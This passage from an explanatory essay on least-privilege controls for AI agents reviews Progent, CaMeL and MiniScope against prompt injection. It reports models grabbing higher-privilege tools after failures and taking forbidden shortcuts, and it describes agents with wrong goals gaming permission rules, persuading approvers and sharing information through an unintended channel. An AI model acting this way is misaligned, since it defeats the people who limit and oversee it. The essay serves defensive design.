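If one in ten of the firm's 200 trips a year failed like this, and each failure took an employee half an hour to fix, the firm would lose ten hours a year. That seems worth it to keep the agent out of the mailbox and away from the main card. An airline that had to rebook thousands of passengers during a storm would lose much more time. Most of the fixes extend the agent's access for one trip only, so the firm doesn't have to choose permanently between the two versions.

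### Systems that researchers have tested

*Progent*, by Shi, He and colleagues (2025), automates this kind of setup. A language model reads the user's request and writes rules that specify which tools the agent may call and with what inputs. Ordinary software then checks every call against the rules and blocks anything they don't allow. As the agent learns more, the language model can propose new rules. The software applies them automatically if they only narrow the agent's permissions, but any expansion needs approval.

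Shi and colleagues tested Progent on AgentDojo, a benchmark of banking, messaging, travel and office tasks. AgentDojo uses indirect prompt injection, which means hiding malicious instructions in material the agent reads, such as emails. They also used ASB, a benchmark with ten other scenarios.

| System | Tested on | Harmful actions | Legitimate tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Progent | AgentDojo | Successful attacks fell from 39.9% to 1.0% | Completion stayed about the same |
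| Progent | ASB | Successful attacks fell from 70.3% to 3.9% | Completion stayed about the same |
| PAuth | AgentDojo and a separate OpenClaw deployment | It blocked every malicious call | It allowed every task |
| MiniScope | Synthetic requests to ten real services | Not among its three measures | Not among its three measures |

Much of Progent's success seems to come from its rules about the details of each tool call. An older defence, which removed whole tools before the agent started, stopped fewer attacks and made the agent fail more legitimate tasks, because it could only block a tool completely or allow every use of it. Most of Progent's reduction in successful attacks came from its initial rules, which cut the attack success rate on AgentDojo to 2.5% without any updates.

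*Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) notes that Progent's guarantees depend on its rules being correct and complete, and that people make mistakes when they write them. On ASB, most of the remaining attacks used tools whose names and descriptions closely resembled those of legitimate tools. Hand-written rules that drew on extra human knowledge stopped all of the remaining attacks.

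CaMeL, which Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues proposed in 2025, instead has a model plan the work as a program, using only the user's request. Text that the agent reads later can't change the plan. Shi and colleagues say that CaMeL requires changes to the agent's internal design and reduces its usefulness. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026), which extends the method to groups of agents, found that CaMeL struggles partly because the planner has to write code that handles a tool's output before seeing any. CaMeL completed a reasonable share of tasks only after the researchers described the exact format of every tool's output. They consider this a modest job that developers do once for each set of tools.

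Zhu, Tseng and colleagues (2025) took a third approach in *MiniScope*. Their system keeps the user's passwords away from the agent, calculates the smallest set of permissions that the agent's plan requires, and asks the user to grant any that are missing, as a phone does with apps. It added only 1% to 6% to running time. The evaluation measured the size of the permission sets, the delay and the burden on users, but not how much harm MiniScope prevents or how many tasks it stops the agent from completing.

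### How often agents have or choose too much access

Using the same calculation, Zhu and colleagues found six real connectors between AI assistants and online services that had more permissions than they needed. When they asked language models to choose the smallest set of permissions, commercial models were right 70% to 83% of the time and open models only 20% to 34%. *Trust Is Not a Score* (2026) cites another study in which leading models left out permissions that a task needed and granted sensitive ones that it didn't need. Telling a model to be stricter might therefore stop it from granting unneeded permissions but make it leave out more of the needed ones.

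Agents also use more access than they need when nobody is attacking them. *When Lower Privileges Suffice* (Yang, Bu and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 models on 544 tasks. Each task came with three lower-privilege tools and three higher-privilege ones, any of which could do the job. The lower-privilege tools sometimes failed with temporary faults, such as a lost connection. Six models used a higher-privilege tool before trying all the lower-privilege ones in more than 30% of tasks. The rate was 64.9% for the small model Qwen3-8B, but below 10% for Claude 4.6 Sonnet, GPT-5.2 and GLM-5.

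These choices mostly look like attempts to get the job done. GPT-5.2 picked a powerful tool immediately in only 5 tasks, but it picked one in 13 tasks after one modest tool had failed and in 35 after two had failed. A person might also try the administrator's account after such failures. But the agent gets the extra access whatever its motive, and if it already has powerful tools, a broken connection may be enough to make it use them. Instructions to prefer modest tools helped only a little once tools began to fail, while further training helped substantially.

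### From outside attackers to wrong goals

Most of these tests involve an attacker who slips instructions to a well-meaning agent. Some of the protections work much less well against an agent whose own goals are wrong.

| Protection | Against planted instructions | Against an agent with wrong goals |
|---|---|---|
| Software checks every call | Blocks calls outside the rules | The same |
| The agent never sees the passwords | Limits what an attacker can steal | Limits what the agent can take |
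| A model writes the rules from the user's request | Works if the user is honest | Works only if that model doesn't share the wrong goals |
| Outside text can't change the plan | Removes the attacker's influence | Little help, because the planner is the problem |
| The user approves expansions | Works if the user pays attention | The same, but the agent can choose when and how to ask |

The third row matters for Progent's results because GPT-4o both ran the agent and wrote its rules in the main tests. If a model tended to seek more access than its tasks required, a second copy might write rules that allowed the first too much. Shi and colleagues also tested other models as agents while GPT-4o wrote the rules, and Progent still worked well. Using a different model to write the rules is therefore practical, although the two models could share a flaw.

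MiniScope's guarantee is the most applicable to a model that seeks power, because MiniScope assumes that an adversary might choose the model. It defines the system as secure if every call the system carries out falls within the permissions the user has granted. But the agent writes the plan from which MiniScope calculates the smallest set of permissions. If the plan includes an unnecessary step, such as reading old bank statements before booking a flight, the set includes permission for that step, and the user has to notice it.

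None of these systems can stop harm done entirely through permitted actions. Shi and colleagues give the example of an attacker who gets an agent to favour one product among several valid choices. The planted instructions in benchmarks often call for actions unrelated to the user's task, which makes them fairly easy to block. An agent with wrong goals could learn the rules, choose the permitted action that best serves those goals and wait for a task that requires more access. The fall from 39.9% to 1.0% is therefore good evidence that software can enforce narrow permissions, but it probably overstates how much those permissions would reduce harm from such an agent.

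### Means and reasons

Least privilege removes an agent's means of seeking power but mostly doesn't change its reasons for seeking it. If the travel agent has goals that extend beyond this trip, more money and access would still be useful to it.

Limits that are too tight can make an attempt to gain power more attractive. To use Carlsmith's comparison, suppose an agent values success at 100, after subtracting what it dislikes about the method, and failure at −50. With broad permissions and a 50% chance of success, an attempt is worth 25. With narrow permissions and a 10% chance, it is worth −35. If the agent can do its job normally, which it values at 10, it would make the attempt only with broad permissions. But if the narrow permissions make the job impossible, and the agent values giving up at −40, it would make the attempt with narrow permissions too.

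The experiments described earlier fit this pattern, since models took forbidden shortcuts about nine times as often when the official route was blocked. A firm that limits an agent's permissions should therefore also give it a working way to finish the job, or at least a way to report that it can't.

The firm would learn little about what the travel agent would do with $20,000 from a year without problems at a $1,500 limit, as with the chat assistant's year of faultless answers.

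### Objections and replies

Many useful jobs seem to need broad authority. An administrator can list what an ordinary program needs because it does a fixed job, but *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (2025) points out that a language model can act as almost any program. It adds that rules about individual tools, which Progent relies on, don't suit agents that operate a computer or browser directly. One reply is that an agent rarely needs all its authority at once. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* accepts that a useful agent's authority has to change as it works, and in the OverAct tests described earlier, agents completed just as many tasks with only the tools they needed. This reply is convincing for short tasks with clear requirements. A firm could split an open-ended job such as "keep the accounts in order" into smaller tasks with separate limits,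 but some jobs do need full control of a system. Least privilege offers little protection for those jobs, so the firm has to decide whether to use an agent at all.

Permissions also build up, because people grant them when a task fails and rarely take them away. *CreepScope* (2026) distinguishes checking each call from keeping privileges minimal over an agent's whole period of use. An agent could pass every check while holding permissions from tasks it finished months ago. Expiry dates solve most of this problem. If one task in ten requires a new permission and none expire, an agent has 50 after 500 tasks. If each expires after 30 tasks, it has about three at any time. However, the agent has to request permissions again when it needs them later, and some work is interrupted. Saltzer and Schroeder warned that withdrawing access immediately can severely disrupt someone who is using it, while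 letting them finish may expose sensitive data.

A third problem is that people who get frequent requests approve them out of habit. Anthropic's paid testers refused only 13.6% of dangerous commands. Requiring two such reviewers to approve each command would raise this to about 25% if they judged independently, so a second reviewer adds little when neither is paying attention. Asking less often makes more sense. Only 6% of Progent's rule changes on AgentDojo needed approval. In a three-month simulation of someone using Gmail through MiniScope, 18% to 60% of requests still needed confirmation, depending on the type of user. Kasneci and Kasneci suggest automating low-risk actions, showing a person structured evidence for medium-risk ones, and requiring verification through a separate channel for the most dangerous. The travel agent could then search freely and interrupt the employee only for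 nonrefundable payments.

Progent's main results are for a careless user who approves every expansion of the agent's permissions. But the model that proposed these expansions was usually trying to follow the user's request. If it were trying to gain access, automatic approval would remove the main barrier to getting it.

Several narrow agents could also pool their access, like the pair that could together add and approve invoices. The natural response is to set a limit for the whole group. *Authority Is Not a String* (2026) describes a system that sets the maximum authority for a task before any agent reads outside material, and sub-agents can receive authority only within that limit. Progent can likewise apply one set of rules to a group of agents. In a test with a coordinator and six specialists, it stopped more than 95% of the attacks that had previously succeeded. *A Theory of Least Autonomy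 in AI* recommends looking for dangerous combinations during system design, although Harrison and colleagues' proof means that no procedure can find every leak in every system.

A group limit works only if it covers all the agents that can communicate. OpenAI's test agents shared information through a package repository that nobody had intended for messaging. In 1975, Saltzer and Schroeder advised designers to minimise shared mechanisms because each one is a potential path for information between users.

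Finally, an agent may ask for more permissions. This is better than taking access without permission, because the firm can see the request and refuse it. But the agent might talk the user into agreeing, as Stix and colleagues warn, and Progent's designers acknowledge that a mistaken approval can undermine its protection. The firm could send requests to someone who doesn't depend on the agent's work, and limit each one to a form that names the permission, the amount and the task. As with the low-bandwidth oracle, this gives the agent little room to persuade the reviewer. The firm should also limit repeated requests, because each one is another chance for a mistaken approval.
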